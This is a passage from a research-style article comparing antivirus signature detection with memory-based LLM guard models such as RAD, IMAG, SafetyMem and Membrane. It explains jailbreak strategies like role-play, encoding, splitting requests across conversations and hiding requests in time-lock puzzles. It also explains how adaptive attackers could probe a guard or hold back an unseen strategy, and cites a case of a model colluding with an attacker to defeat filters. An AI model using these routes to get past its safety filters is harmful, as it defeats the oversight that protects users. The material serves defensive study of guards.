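|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2010 | 15 | 23,237 | Scan only | 37–62% | 2–98 |
| 7 March 2014 | 13 | 1,200 | Scan, then run what the scan missed | 57–98% | 1–16 |
| 3 March 2015 | 12 | 1,463 | Scan, then run what the scan missed | 47–99% | 1–77 |

In AV-Comparatives' 2010 test, products typically caught around half of the new malware by scanning alone, so they were doing more than recognising known files. The test can't show how much of this was due to heuristics, because AV-Comparatives counted them together with generic signatures. The results may also overstate the industry's performance, since five companies, including McAfee and AVG, chose not to appear in the report.

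The later tests gave behaviour monitoring a chance to act and used far fewer samples, so their higher scores don't show that products improved. Scores could also change a lot between similar tests. Microsoft's product caught 75% in 2014 and 53% in 2015, while Bitdefender's stayed steady at 98% and 99%. Some products relied on the user's judgement. In 2015, Emsisoft's product blocked 53% by itself and asked the user what to do about most of the rest. AV-Comparatives gave half credit for each question, which raised the product's score to 76%.

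Products with more false alarms didn't necessarily detect more. In 2010, Panda's product caught 61% of the new malware with 98 false alarms, and F-Secure's caught 56% with two. In 2015, ESET's product caught 86% with one false alarm, while Avast's caught 67% with 77. The false alarms were counted on the testers' own collection of clean files, so they don't show the rate a user should expect. AV-Comparatives considered false alarms when giving awards. After the February 2009 test, it penalised Avira's product, which had led on detection by some margin, according to Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009).

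All the new malware in the 2010 test appeared within eight days of the freeze, and the later tests also used samples from shortly after the freeze. These tests therefore can't show how far detection would fall if a product went several months without updates.

Virus Bulletin, a security publication that also tests products, introduced a similar test in February 2009. Hawes (2009), in *VB RAP testing*, explains that it was meant to show how well products kept up with new malware and how well they detected it in advance. Virus Bulletin later retired the test, and its *VB100 methodology* says that measuring products after they lose internet access had gradually become less relevant. The latest test in AV-Comparatives' own series is from 2015.

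AV-Comparatives defended testing without the internet. Many antivirus products look files up on the company's servers, known as the cloud, and some companies objected that the tests switched this off. AV-Comparatives called the objection a "marketing excuse" and said that cloud services mostly relied on lists of known malware and usually could not judge a completely new file. In a few cases, cloud-dependent products took weeks to detect every sample even with the service switched on.

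### What signatures do now

The closest recent test is AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), which tested 20 fully updated products on 10,000 samples in March 2026. The testers had stopped collecting samples at the start of February, so companies had about a month to add them to their databases. The test therefore measures protection against recent malware rather than malware that nobody has seen.

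On average, the products detected 91.2% of the samples by scanning offline and 96.8% by scanning with an internet connection. When the testers ran the remaining samples, still online, average protection rose to 99.79%. For every 10,000 samples, the products stopped an average of about 299 more once the malware ran, and about 21 got through.

Offline scans use both signatures and heuristics, and AV-Comparatives doesn't report them separately, so the share caught by signatures alone is unknown. Results also vary widely between products, which the averages don't show. Panda's product detected 56.1% of the malware offline and 88.2% online but reached 99.17% after execution, with 54 false alarms, the most of any product. Kaspersky's product reached 99.97% with two false alarms. Half of the 20 products use one of three detection engines, so the results are less independent than they look.

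AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test* (2026) describes a high score on malware detection alone as "effortless" for a company willing to use lax signatures or heuristics and accept the false alarms.

Signatures remain useful because most malware that reaches a user isn't new to the antivirus company. A scanner can also check for them quickly, before the program starts. Many products in the March 2026 test also use signatures or reputation data in the cloud, so they don't have to store every signature on the user's computer. A company can update the cloud data for everyone at once, and a product can use it to check whether a suspicious file is on a list of trusted software. According to AV-Comparatives, products can raise more false alarms offline because they can't make that check.

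AV-Comparatives says that keeping some detection rules in the cloud also prevents malware authors from adapting to them quickly. An attacker who has only the installed product can't examine those rules, but can still run the product to see whether it blocks a new variant. Keeping rules in the cloud therefore probably slows adaptation without preventing it.

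## What has been proved about the limits of detection

Well-known proofs show that no detector can be right about every program, that being right can take impractically long, and that attackers can force mistakes on any system that learns signatures from samples. None of these proofs sets a maximum share of attacks that a detector can catch. That maximum, the coverage ceiling, is a fourth limit, and it depends on how many of the possible attacks the stored patterns cover.

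### No detector can be right about every program

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) proved that perfect virus detection is impossible. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus by its ability to infect other programs, so a detector has to decide whether a program infects others, not whether it does damage.

Suppose somebody writes a perfect detector, *D*. Given any program, *D* always finishes and answers "virus" if the program infects others and "not a virus" if it doesn't. Somebody else can then write a program, *CV*, that contains *D* and does the following:

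1. Run *D* on *CV* itself.
2. If the answer is "virus", do nothing.
3. If the answer is "not a virus", infect another program.

If *D* answers "virus", *CV* never infects anything, so it isn't a virus. If *D* answers "not a virus", *CV* infects another program, so it is one. *D* is wrong either way, so a perfect detector can't exist. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Alan Turing had used much the same argument to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

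Cohen also used the argument to show that a scanner can't have a perfect general test for whether two versions of a virus do the same thing. If such a test existed, two versions could run the test on themselves and act on the result. If it returned "the same", one version would print 1 and the other would print 0, so the result would be wrong. If it returned "different", neither would print anything, so they would behave identically and the result would again be wrong.

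Cohen argued that detection by behaviour has the same limit. A compiler fits his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, which it does only on certain inputs. To predict when this will happen, a detector would have to recognise those inputs by reading them, and Cohen had already shown that reading alone can't always give the right answer. His argument concerns precise identification, and a behaviour monitor can still block a harmful action when a program attempts it.

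Cohen thought that a defender could always detect a particular virus once it was known. His example virus began with the line 1234567, so a scanner could block any program that began that way. The virus writer could then evade the scanner by changing the line to 123456.

In 2000, Chess and White described a single virus that no detector can identify perfectly, even when the defender has a copy of it. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) compares this result with Cohen's proof that every detector is wrong about some program. Chess and White's virus contains a small routine, which it replaces with a random program each time it spreads. Before spreading, each copy runs its routine on itself and exits if the routine returns "true". For any detector, there is a possible copy whose routine is that same detector. The detector is wrong about this copy either way, because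 the copy exits without spreading if the detector labels it a virus and spreads if the detector labels it harmless.

The defender can get around both proofs by accepting some false alarms. Apart from the routine, the virus that Chess and White describe is the same in every copy, so a scanner could flag any program that contains the constant part. It would catch every copy that spreads, and its only false alarms would be programs that contain the virus's code but don't spread, which hardly anybody would want to run. Cohen suggested accepting both false alarms and missed viruses "in order to detect a large number of viruses", for example by setting a threshold for actions that are rare in normal use. He warned that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it.

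The undecidability proofs would still hold if a detector were wrong about only one program in a trillion, so they can't explain a low detection rate. They are also consistent with the March 2026 test in which antivirus products stopped an average of 99.79% of recent malware. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) similarly argues that the impossibility results are a reason to aim for solutions that work well in practice rather than to give up.

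### Perfect detection can take too long

Cohen's proof uses a theoretical computer with unlimited memory. A real computer's memory has a finite number of possible states, so a program running on it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, a larger computer could run the program until it stopped or began to repeat, and then determine whether it is a virus. Virus detection is therefore decidable for programs of limited size on real machines, but the answer may take far too long to compute.

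Spinellis proved in *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete* (2003) that reliably identifying viruses of limited length is an NP-complete problem. The proof links virus detection to *satisfiability*, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-complete problem would also give fast methods for many other hard problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

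Spinellis imagines a virus that carries a formula with *N* variables, a flag that starts as "false" and a counter that starts at 0. Each time the virus copies itself, it reads the binary digits of the counter as values for the variables and tests the formula. If the formula is true, the flag becomes "true" and stays that way in all later copies. The counter then goes up by one. When it reaches 2^*N*, the virus has tried every combination.

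With the formula "(*x*₀ or *x*₁) and not *x*₀", the first four generations go as follows.

| Counter | *x*₀ | *x*₁ | Formula | Flag in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

The next copy has its counter at 4 and its flag set to "true". A scanner that receives a file in this state has to decide whether it descends from the original virus. It does if and only if some combination of values makes the formula true. A detector that could decide this quickly and without error for any formula could therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

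The scanner could always find the answer by running the virus through all its generations. Two variables give four combinations to test, but 100 give about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a computer testing a billion a second about 40 trillion years.

This is a worst case, and Spinellis points out a faster alternative. A "good-enough" detector could flag every file that contained the virus's copying code, whatever the flag and counter were, in time proportional to the file's length. It would wrongly flag files that the virus could never have produced, such as one whose flag is "true" although its formula can never be true. Users would probably tolerate that. Spinellis leaves open whether metamorphic viruses could come to vary so much that such shortcuts would flag many legitimate files or miss real viruses.

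### Attackers can force mistakes on a system that learns signatures

From about 2003, researchers built systems that generated signatures for network attacks automatically, because analysis by hand was slow. These systems compare attack traffic with normal traffic to find short byte patterns, called tokens, that are typical of the attack. The signature is often a list of tokens that must all be present. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved that an attacker can force any such system to make at least a certain number of mistakes.

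Suppose that the true signature has *n* tokens. For each one, the attacker adds decoys until the learner sees *r* tokens that are equally likely to be the real one. This leaves *r*^*n* possible signatures. The learner then receives one string of bytes at a time, predicts whether it is an attack, finds out the correct answer and updates itself in any way it likes. If the learner is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same prediction from the same information, the attacker can force at least

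*n* log₂ *r*

mistakes. A learner that makes some of its choices at random can still expect at least half as many.

For example, five real tokens with 16 candidates each give 16⁵ = 1,048,576 possible signatures, and the attacker can force 5 × 4 = 20 mistakes. The attacker first sends a string that contains every candidate for the other four tokens but only eight of the 16 for the first. The string is an attack only if the real first token is among those eight, which the learner cannot determine. The attacker can work out the learner's prediction in advance and choose a string for which it is wrong. Each mistake halves the number of candidates left for that token, so the learner identifies the first token after four mistakes and all five after 20.

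Twenty mistakes might be acceptable, and the existing learning algorithm Winnow makes only somewhat more than the minimum. The number of mistakes gets much larger if the learner may make only one kind.

| What the learner may do | Mistakes the attacker can force | With *n* = 5 and *r* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss attacks and raise false alarms | *n* log₂ *r* | 20 |
| Miss attacks but never raise a false alarm | *n*(*r* − 1) | 75 missed attacks |
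| Raise false alarms but never miss an attack | *r*^*n* − 1 | 1,048,575 false alarms |

A learner that must never raise a false alarm has to start by requiring all 80 tokens, because any of them might be necessary. The attacker leaves out one more decoy in each attack, so the learner misses 75 attacks before only the five real tokens are left. A learner that must never miss an attack has to flag every string that fits any of the million or so possible signatures. The attacker can send harmless strings that each fit just one signature, so each false alarm rules out only one. Venkataraman and colleagues explain that an attack reveals much more about the signature than a harmless string does.

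The proof assumes that the attacker knows what kind of learner the defender uses and can make convincing decoys. It also assumes that the learner always receives the correct label afterwards and that the true signature never changes. These last two assumptions help the defender, because under them the best learners eventually stop making mistakes. If the labels were poisoned or the signature changed, even those learners might keep making mistakes indefinitely.

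Decoys work less well if the real tokens rarely appear together in normal traffic. Suppose the signature has ten tokens, with 16 candidates for each, but no more than five of the real ones ever occur together in normal traffic. If the learner only has to classify attacks and normal traffic correctly, the guaranteed minimum falls from 40 mistakes to 4. The minimum of 4 applies to learners that add up weighted features, as many heuristic scanners do. A particular learner may still make many more mistakes.

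A later paper, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), measures how many examples a learner needs instead of how many mistakes it makes. The learner also has to find a rule that requires several features to be present, but the attacker can change a limited number of bits in each input. The number of examples needed for a reliable rule grows exponentially with that limit. The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is not true of real programs or prompts.

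### A finite store covers a finite part of the space

As noted earlier, if each entry covers *g* variants, covering all *F* variants takes at least *F*/*g* entries. A detector with only *m* entries therefore catches at most a share of *mg*/*F* when all variants are equally likely. This limit is the closest to a true ceiling on coverage, but it depends entirely on the actual values of *F* and *g*.

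In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Song, Locasto and colleagues tried to estimate *F* for the decryptors in malicious code sent over a network. They searched for ten-byte strings that, when run as code, repeatedly modified the memory around them, as a decryptor does. They started with about 45,000 strings from existing attack tools, altered and recombined them, ran the results in an emulator and kept those that behaved this way. After several weeks, they had found about two million different strings, with no sign of running out.

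The strings had almost no pattern in common, and on average their bytes looked close to random. Song and colleagues concluded that complete decryptors of 30 bytes could require on the order of 2²⁴⁰ signatures. In the longer 2009 version of the paper, they call the task "likely an intractable problem", at least for signatures and some kinds of statistical model.

The search supports the view that there are far too many decryptors to list, but it doesn't establish the figure of 2²⁴⁰, which is the number of all possible 30-byte strings, whether or not they decrypt anything. Even for ten bytes, the two million strings it found are less than two in a billion billion of the possibilities. The search also accepted any string that modified itself enough, and a working decryptor has to do more than that.

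The number of possible variants is also a poor guide to how many an attacker actually uses. Song and colleagues generated 10,000 samples with each of six existing attack engines. One engine, CLET, left the same nine-byte string in every decryptor, and two others left even larger fixed sections, so signatures could detect all three. A fourth engine, ADMmutate, produced output nearly as varied as random data. The only fixed part Song and colleagues found was four bytes long, which they considered too short for a signature. They expected engines to improve and recommended that defenders model normal traffic instead of attacks.

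### Which of these limits apply to prompt filters

Some of the text a guard model has to judge is code. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, to this case. The theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes is permissible, unless the rules permit all programs or none. A filter therefore can't always tell whether code written by a language model is malware. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply in practice, since prompts, outputs and computer memory are all limited in size. It is even less relevant to ordinary requests in plain language.

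A second result, unlike the first, holds for texts of limited length. Suppose that a user can tell the language model to put its answer into any code, that the model does so without error, and that the filter sees only the output and doesn't know the code. Any harmless-looking text could then be the coded form of a harmful one. If the filter has to block every text that the user could decode into something harmful, it has to block everything, and the only alternative is to permit everything.

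The conclusion follows from a very strict standard, under which a weather report is impermissible if somebody might have agreed on a code in which it means something else. A filter that also checks the prompt may find the instructions for the code, and Glukhov and colleagues don't prove that filtering prompts is impossible in this sense. They also acknowledge that language models often make mistakes when applying such codes, although a model that can run programs makes fewer. The result is most relevant to guards that check only a model's responses.

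Their third argument applies to any guard that judges one exchange at a time. A user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. Each answer is permissible by itself, so a guard could judge all of them correctly and still not prevent the harm. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a security problem, by controlling who has access and monitoring what each user does over time.

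The closest counterpart to Spinellis's result comes from cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve, so an attacker can hide a request in an ordinary-looking prompt that the model has time to uncover but the filter doesn't. If the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key, even much slower filters fail.

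Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for outputs. For any language model, there could be another that produced harmful outputs which no efficient filter could distinguish from the first model's, even if the filter ran for longer than the model itself. The proof uses a definition of harm designed for the purpose, so it shows that such models are possible but not that they are common.

The result for prompts requires the guard model to be smaller and faster than the model it protects, which is usually the case. Ball and colleagues argue that this has to be so, because a company with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model. The result also requires the protected model to look for hidden requests and carry them out, and the proof gives no evidence that any existing model does this. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may seem contrived, but they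 answer that flaws which looked artificial have led to real attacks before, such as a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how often today's guards fail.

The theorems also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internal state. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters external to a model's architecture and weights. The proofs don't cover a guard that reads the internal state while the model processes a prompt, as some guards with a memory store do. Once the model has uncovered a hidden request, that state may contain some trace of it, though the guard would still have to recognise it.

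The result on learned signatures could carry over more directly to guard models. Venkataraman and colleagues say that it applies to other systems that rely on features an attacker can manipulate, and a jailbreak writer can add irrelevant details to a prompt. A guard that stored the prompt might then match later prompts on those details and fail to recognize the trick. But the formulas don't transfer, because a guard that compares embeddings isn't looking for a fixed list of tokens. The theorem alone therefore can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how many mistakes such a guard would make.

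### What a store of past attacks could cover

The calculation for a finite store applies to any guard that recognises only what resembles its exemplars. The following figures are made up for illustration. Suppose that a jailbreak has 30 details, each with two interchangeable versions. This gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, variants, and suppose that all are equally likely. If a guard has stored a million of them and each exemplar matches only itself, its coverage is

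1,000,000 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.093%.

Ten times as many exemplars would raise this to only 0.93%.

Now suppose instead that all attacks come from 50 strategies, that each strategy is equally frequent, and that one exemplar is enough to recognise every later attack that uses the same strategy. When *k* strategies are still unseen, the next attack has a *k*/50 chance of revealing one of them, so the average wait is 50/*k* attacks. The expected number of attacks before the guard has seen all 50 is therefore

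50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 225.

The guard becomes useful well before then. After storing *n* random attacks, it has a 1 − 0.98^*n* chance of recognising the next one, which is 64% after 50 attacks, 87% after 100 and 99% after 225.

Both calculations could describe the same set of attacks. If the 2³⁰ variants were divided equally among the 50 strategies, each would have about 21 million. The guard's ceiling would be below 0.1% if an exemplar matched one exact wording and close to 100% if it matched a whole strategy. Real guards presumably fall in between. There is some evidence that jailbreaks reuse a limited set of tactics, which would bring the ceiling closer to 100%.

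The figure of 225 also depends on attacks arriving at random, as they might if most people copied jailbreaks from websites. An adaptive attacker, who chooses which strategy to use, could keep one of the 50 secret until it was needed against an important target. The defender could then store 225,000 attacks without seeing that strategy. Meanwhile, the guard would catch nearly everything, so the defender couldn't tell from its record that a strategy was missing.

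An attacker who could test prompts against the guard could try one strategy after another until one got through, then use it until the defender stored an example. The guard's 99% chance of recognising a random attack would offer little protection, because the attacker would be searching for the remaining 1%. If the guard already covered all 50 strategies, the attacker would have to invent a new one, which might take much more work than rewording an old one.

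## How guard models use a memory of past attacks

A stored example can cover a single wording of an attack or a whole strategy, depending on what the guard stores and what it does when it finds a match. Some guards store the text of past attacks and block any prompt that is similar enough to one of them. Others store written descriptions of the tricks, and a language model decides whether one applies to the new prompt.

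### The shared pipeline

Most of these guards work in four steps.

1. An embedding model turns the new prompt into an embedding.
2. The guard compares this embedding with those in the memory store and picks out the closest entries.
3. The guard blocks or allows the prompt, either because of how close the entries are or after a language model has read them.
4. The guard, or the people who run it, may then add or change an entry.

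The comparison usually relies on cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction. For embeddings *a* and *b*, it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|).

The dot product *a* · *b* multiplies each number in *a* by the number in the same place in *b* and adds up the results. The length |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

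Suppose a user writes, "You are a pirate captain. Teach your crew to tie a bowline." The prompt is harmless but uses role-play, as many jailbreaks do. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Let the prompt's embedding be (2, 2, 1), and let the store contain three entries.

| Stored entry | Label | Embedding | Similarity to the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pirate who ignores all rules explains how to build a weapon | Attack | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 |
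| A question about how to tie a bowline | Harmless | (0, 3, 4) | 0.67 |
| A question about train times | Harmless | (2, −2, 1) | 0.11 |

For the first entry, *a* · *b* is 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 8, and both lengths are 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89.

A guard that blocks every prompt whose similarity to a stored attack is at least 0.8 would block this one. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would let it through, along with any reworded jailbreak that scored 0.88. A language model that read the two closest entries could detect that the stored attack was a request for a weapon and the new prompt is a request for a knot, and it would probably allow the prompt.

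If a reviewer later confirms that the prompt was harmless, the guard can store it with that label. The next request for a sailing lesson from a pirate may then be closest to a harmless entry. This helps a guard that compares new prompts with both stored attacks and harmless entries, but not one that only measures similarity to attacks.

Before a guard model can update its memory, someone or something has to work out what the right decision was. Antivirus companies had analysts to do this, while guard models depend on labelled datasets, a second language model or a simulated answer. If an attack succeeds and nobody notices, the guard gets no new example from it.

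### Guards that store prompts

Class-RAG, which Meta researchers described in 2024, is an early example. It retrieves labelled safe and unsafe prompts and gives them to a language model trained to classify content. RAR, from 2025, is for chatbots that already search a collection of documents before they answer. The operator adds entries marked as malicious to that collection, and the system rejects any query that retrieves them.

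*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a method that adds retrieved examples to the protected model's context, the text it reads before it answers. In the preliminary study that led to this method, a very small set of examples of safe behaviour against one jailbreak made a model much more robust to that type of attack. The retrieved examples show the model how to behave but don't produce a verdict on the prompt, and the model may still comply with the attack.

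*Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard called RAD, which retrieves examples from a database of known attacks. RAD uses them to infer the request hidden in a new prompt and the strategy that disguises it. For the pirate prompt, RAD might infer that the strategy is role-play and that the user wants to know how to tie a bowline, which is plainly a harmless request.

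A defender can cover a newly discovered attack strategy by updating RAD's database, without training a model. The defender can also adjust how cautious RAD is. A more cautious setting blocks more attacks but also refuses more harmless prompts.

RAD extracts the request hidden in a prompt before judging that request, much as an antivirus scanner lets a virus decrypt itself in an emulator before scanning it. An emulator recovers the virus body exactly if it runs the decryptor correctly, but RAD has to infer the hidden request and can get it wrong.

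### Guards that store a model's internal state

While a language model processes a prompt, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, or hidden states. IMAG, a guard originally called MAAG, stores these activations instead of the prompt's text. It has one memory bank for attacks and another for harmless prompts.

IMAG first runs a new prompt through a language model and searches both banks for activations similar to those the prompt produces. This lets it stop known attacks quickly. If the result is unclear, one language model simulates a response to the prompt, and another reviews the simulation to decide whether the prompt was an attack.

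IMAG first puts new samples in a short-term memory that it doesn't search, so a doubtful sample can't immediately affect other decisions. It moves a sample into long-term memory only if the sample is a new kind of attack or a particularly good example. Further examples of a known attack join those already in the bank, and harmless samples go into the harmless bank. The long-term memory therefore changes mainly by growing.

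The simulation is similar to running a suspect file in an emulator, because it tests what the prompt leads to instead of what it looks like. It also has a similar weakness, because a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another, just as some decryptors fail in an emulator of the wrong processor. IMAG's developers ran the simulation on GPT-4o mini to protect smaller open models.

The developers also tested each stage on its own. One type of attack hid the request in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. On one of the protected models, the memory search alone detected none of these attacks, the simulation alone detected 88% and the full system detected 60%. Adding the memory search therefore seems to have made the guard worse at catching them, perhaps because the search matched some to harmless entries and cleared them before the simulation could run. The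 search helped against attacks that cast the model in a role, where the simulation alone caught 57% and the full system caught 76%.

kNNGuard also compares activations. Its name refers to the *k*-nearest-neighbours method, which labels a new item according to the labels of the *k* stored items closest to it.

### Guards that store attack patterns and rules

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyMem*, use two memory stores, one for attack patterns and one for rules.

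SafetyMem stores each pattern with a name, an explanation and a list of past jailbreaks that used it. To store a new jailbreak, SafetyMem compares it with every jailbreak on those lists. If the highest similarity is above 0.5, a language model checks whether the new jailbreak uses the same pattern. If it does, SafetyMem adds it to that pattern's list. If it doesn't, or if nothing was similar enough, the language model writes a new pattern. Wang and colleagues started with about 6,400 jailbreaks, removed duplicates, filtered the rest, and built their store from the remaining 858.

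A language model follows the rules when it examines a prompt. One rule is to check for emotional manipulation, such as appeals to sympathy. To improve the rules, SafetyMem applies them to prompts with known labels, including 300 harmless ones. After a wrong answer, a language model reviews the failure and either modifies a rule or adds one, with a preference for modifying. SafetyMem then tries the prompt again, up to three times. The published procedure includes no way to delete a rule or a pattern.

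SafetyMem also tries to anticipate variants of the harmful prompts it blocks. For each blocked prompt, a language model writes three new versions designed to get past the current patterns and rules. Any version that succeeds becomes another case to learn from. The language model only samples some of the possible rewordings, whereas analysts could list every decryptor that the virus Memorial was able to build.

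Once the stores are ready, SafetyMem searches for patterns using a score that is 70% embedding similarity and 30% keyword overlap. If the pirate prompt has a keyword score of 0.4 against the stored weapon prompt, its combined score is 0.7 × 0.89 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.74. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so SafetyMem retrieves the role-play pattern.

If a stored pattern scores above 0.5, a language model reads it along with the prompt and the rules. Before giving a verdict, the model assesses what the user wants, whether the rules forbid it and what might follow from complying. If no pattern scores above 0.5, the model judges the prompt using only the rules.

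Wang and colleagues removed each store in turn and tested the system on jailbreaks with well-hidden intent. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 84% without any defence and 12% with the full system. It rose to 17% when they removed the patterns and to 22% when they removed the rules. Removing the rules weakened the defence more, although only the patterns depend on similarity to a stored attack.

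A retrieved pattern can also make the verdict worse. In one published example, a user asks for a crime story whose hero considers bribing the police but then chooses "the path of righteousness". The language model found no risk when it judged the prompt without a retrieved pattern, but flagged it after reading one. Wang and colleagues present this as a successful detection, but it looks more like a false alarm.

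Defenders can store a published attack before anyone tries it on the model they protect. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that takes jailbreak prompts from public datasets, along with about 900 responses that jailbreaks produced. It also summarises 30 research papers on jailbreaks into descriptions of attack strategies, and it updates its collection automatically. LiSA is another guard that stores rules.

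### Membrane: when to block and when to allow

A store that contains only attacks gives a guard reasons to block prompts but none to allow them. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of reason in each entry, called a cell. A cell describes an attack's strategy, requested action and intended harm. It then states when to block a prompt and describes similar requests that the guard should allow. If the guard protects an agent (a model that can use tools such as email), the cell also describes the tool action and when that action is safe.

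The strategy comes from a fixed list of eight, plus "other":

- asking directly
- persuasion
- giving the model a role
- splitting a request into pieces
- encoding it
- preparing the ground over several messages
- hiding it in a harmless task
- disguising individual words.

A cell for role-play might contain a rule to block prompts that use a character to get instructions for causing harm, and to allow role-play about harmless subjects such as knots.

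#### How Membrane judges a prompt

Membrane embeds the whole text of each cell, so it compares a new prompt with a description of a trick instead of with an earlier prompt. It rescales cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 + cos) / 2.

A similarity of 0.89 becomes a score of about 0.94. The rescaling doesn't affect which cells are closest.

The search first collects the 15 closest cells. A language model called the Retrieval Critic then marks each one "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply", and normally removes the last group. Up to five of the remaining cells go to the guard, another language model, which gives the verdict. If the critic rejects every cell, the guard still receives some of the closest ones. Membrane has no similarity score above which it must block a prompt.

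#### How Membrane changes its store

Membrane learns from pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless but similar. The guard judges both prompts, and the result shows whether it let the harmful one through, refused the harmless one or got both right. A language model called the Memory Planner then chooses one of four actions.

| Action | When the planner should choose it | Effect on the store |
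|---|---|---|
| Create | No retrieved cell covers the attack | Adds a new cell |
| Update | A cell covers the attack, but its conditions need improving | Overwrites that cell |
| Delete | A cell misled the guard | Removes that cell |
| Skip | A cell already covers the attack well | None |

For example, if the guard had refused the pirate prompt, the planner could update the role-play cell so that it more clearly allowed harmless lessons. If the guard let through an attack that a cell already described, the planner could tighten that cell's blocking conditions.

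Another language model, the Memory Writer, writes the text of new and updated cells. Ordinary code then checks the format and rejects a new cell if its cosine similarity to an existing one is above 0.85. The store holds at most 200 cells. Once it is full, Membrane can still update existing cells, but it must delete some to make room for new ones.

During live use, nobody labels the prompts in advance. Choi and colleagues simulated this by having a reviewer model, from a different family than the guard, judge each interaction without seeing the correct labels. But they still supplied a ready-made harmless counterpart for every attack, and left writing counterparts during live use to future work.

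#### How general the cells are

Choi and colleagues intend one cell to cover the same strategy across many topics, but their examples only partly achieve this. In one, an attacker asks where traffickers sell ivory and presents the question as academic research. The planner recorded that existing cells dealt with persuasion and non-violent crimes, but created a new cell because none dealt with wildlife trafficking. The new cell has a general title, but its description of what the attacker wants mentions ivory. Its condition for allowing a prompt copies, almost word for word, the prompt's harmless counterpart, a request for places to see and photograph elephants legally. One of the other three published cells also copies its harmless counterpart.

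If this happens often, the store will have closer to one cell per topic than one per strategy, and each cell will cover fewer attacks. The effect can't be extreme, however, because a few cells provided most of the benefit. Choi and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the guard misses attacks or refuses harmless prompts. Learning from 80 pairs raised F1 by about 33 points, and the first seven pairs accounted for 20 of those points.

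Choi and colleagues also compared several kinds of memory, using the same guard for each. They used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and averaged the results over plain requests and six types of jailbreak. The requests in the test were new to the guard, although the types of jailbreak were not.

| What the guard could retrieve | Attack success rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
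| Nothing | 52.8% | 4.3% |
| Past prompts with the guard's verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% |
| Descriptions of attacks | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| Cells learned from pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% |
| The same cells, filtered by the critic | 11.2% | 3.9% |

Storing past prompts lowered the attack success rate by about 10 points, while storing descriptions of attacks lowered it by about 37. The descriptions alone made the guard refuse many more harmless prompts, but learning from pairs almost entirely eliminated these extra refusals. These results suggest that storing raw prompts makes poor use of the attacks a defender has collected, at least for a guard with only eight billion parameters.

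### Which guards are signature matchers?

Premise 2 of the argument against memory stores is that a guard that improves by adding retrieved examples detects attacks by matching stored patterns. Whether this is true of a particular guard depends mainly on which component produces the verdict.

| Guard | What it stores | What gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| RAR | Marked malicious entries | A match |
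| IMAG, memory search | Activations from attacks and harmless prompts | A match, if it is clear enough |
| IMAG, simulation | Nothing | A language model that reviews a simulated response |
| Class-RAG | Labelled prompts | A language model that reads the closest ones |
| Safety Context Retrieval | Examples of safe behaviour | The protected model, by refusing or complying |
| RAD | Known attacks | A judgement based on the inferred request and strategy |
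| SafetyMem | Attack patterns and rules | A language model that reads one pattern and the rules |
| Membrane | Conditions for blocking and allowing | A language model that reads up to five cells |

One way to tell the two kinds apart is to imagine the guard with an empty store. A signature scanner with no signatures detects nothing, and the same would be true of RAR and IMAG's memory search. Premise 2 is true of both. Their entries cover similar prompts as well as identical ones, so the entries are closer to generic signatures than to exact strings of bytes. Both still miss a prompt that isn't close to any stored attack. IMAG as a whole is not a signature matcher, because it can send such a prompt to the simulation.

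Membrane's guard, by contrast, blocked 47% of attacks with nothing to retrieve and 89% with the full memory, so the memory accounted for a little under half of its detections. Premise 2 is false of this guard as a whole, but it may still be true of what the memory adds. If an attacker finds a trick that no cell describes, the guard should perform roughly as it would without a memory. It would then miss about half of attacks, which is still much better than a scanner without a matching signature. It could miss more if the attacker picks the type of jailbreak that the guard handles worst by itself.

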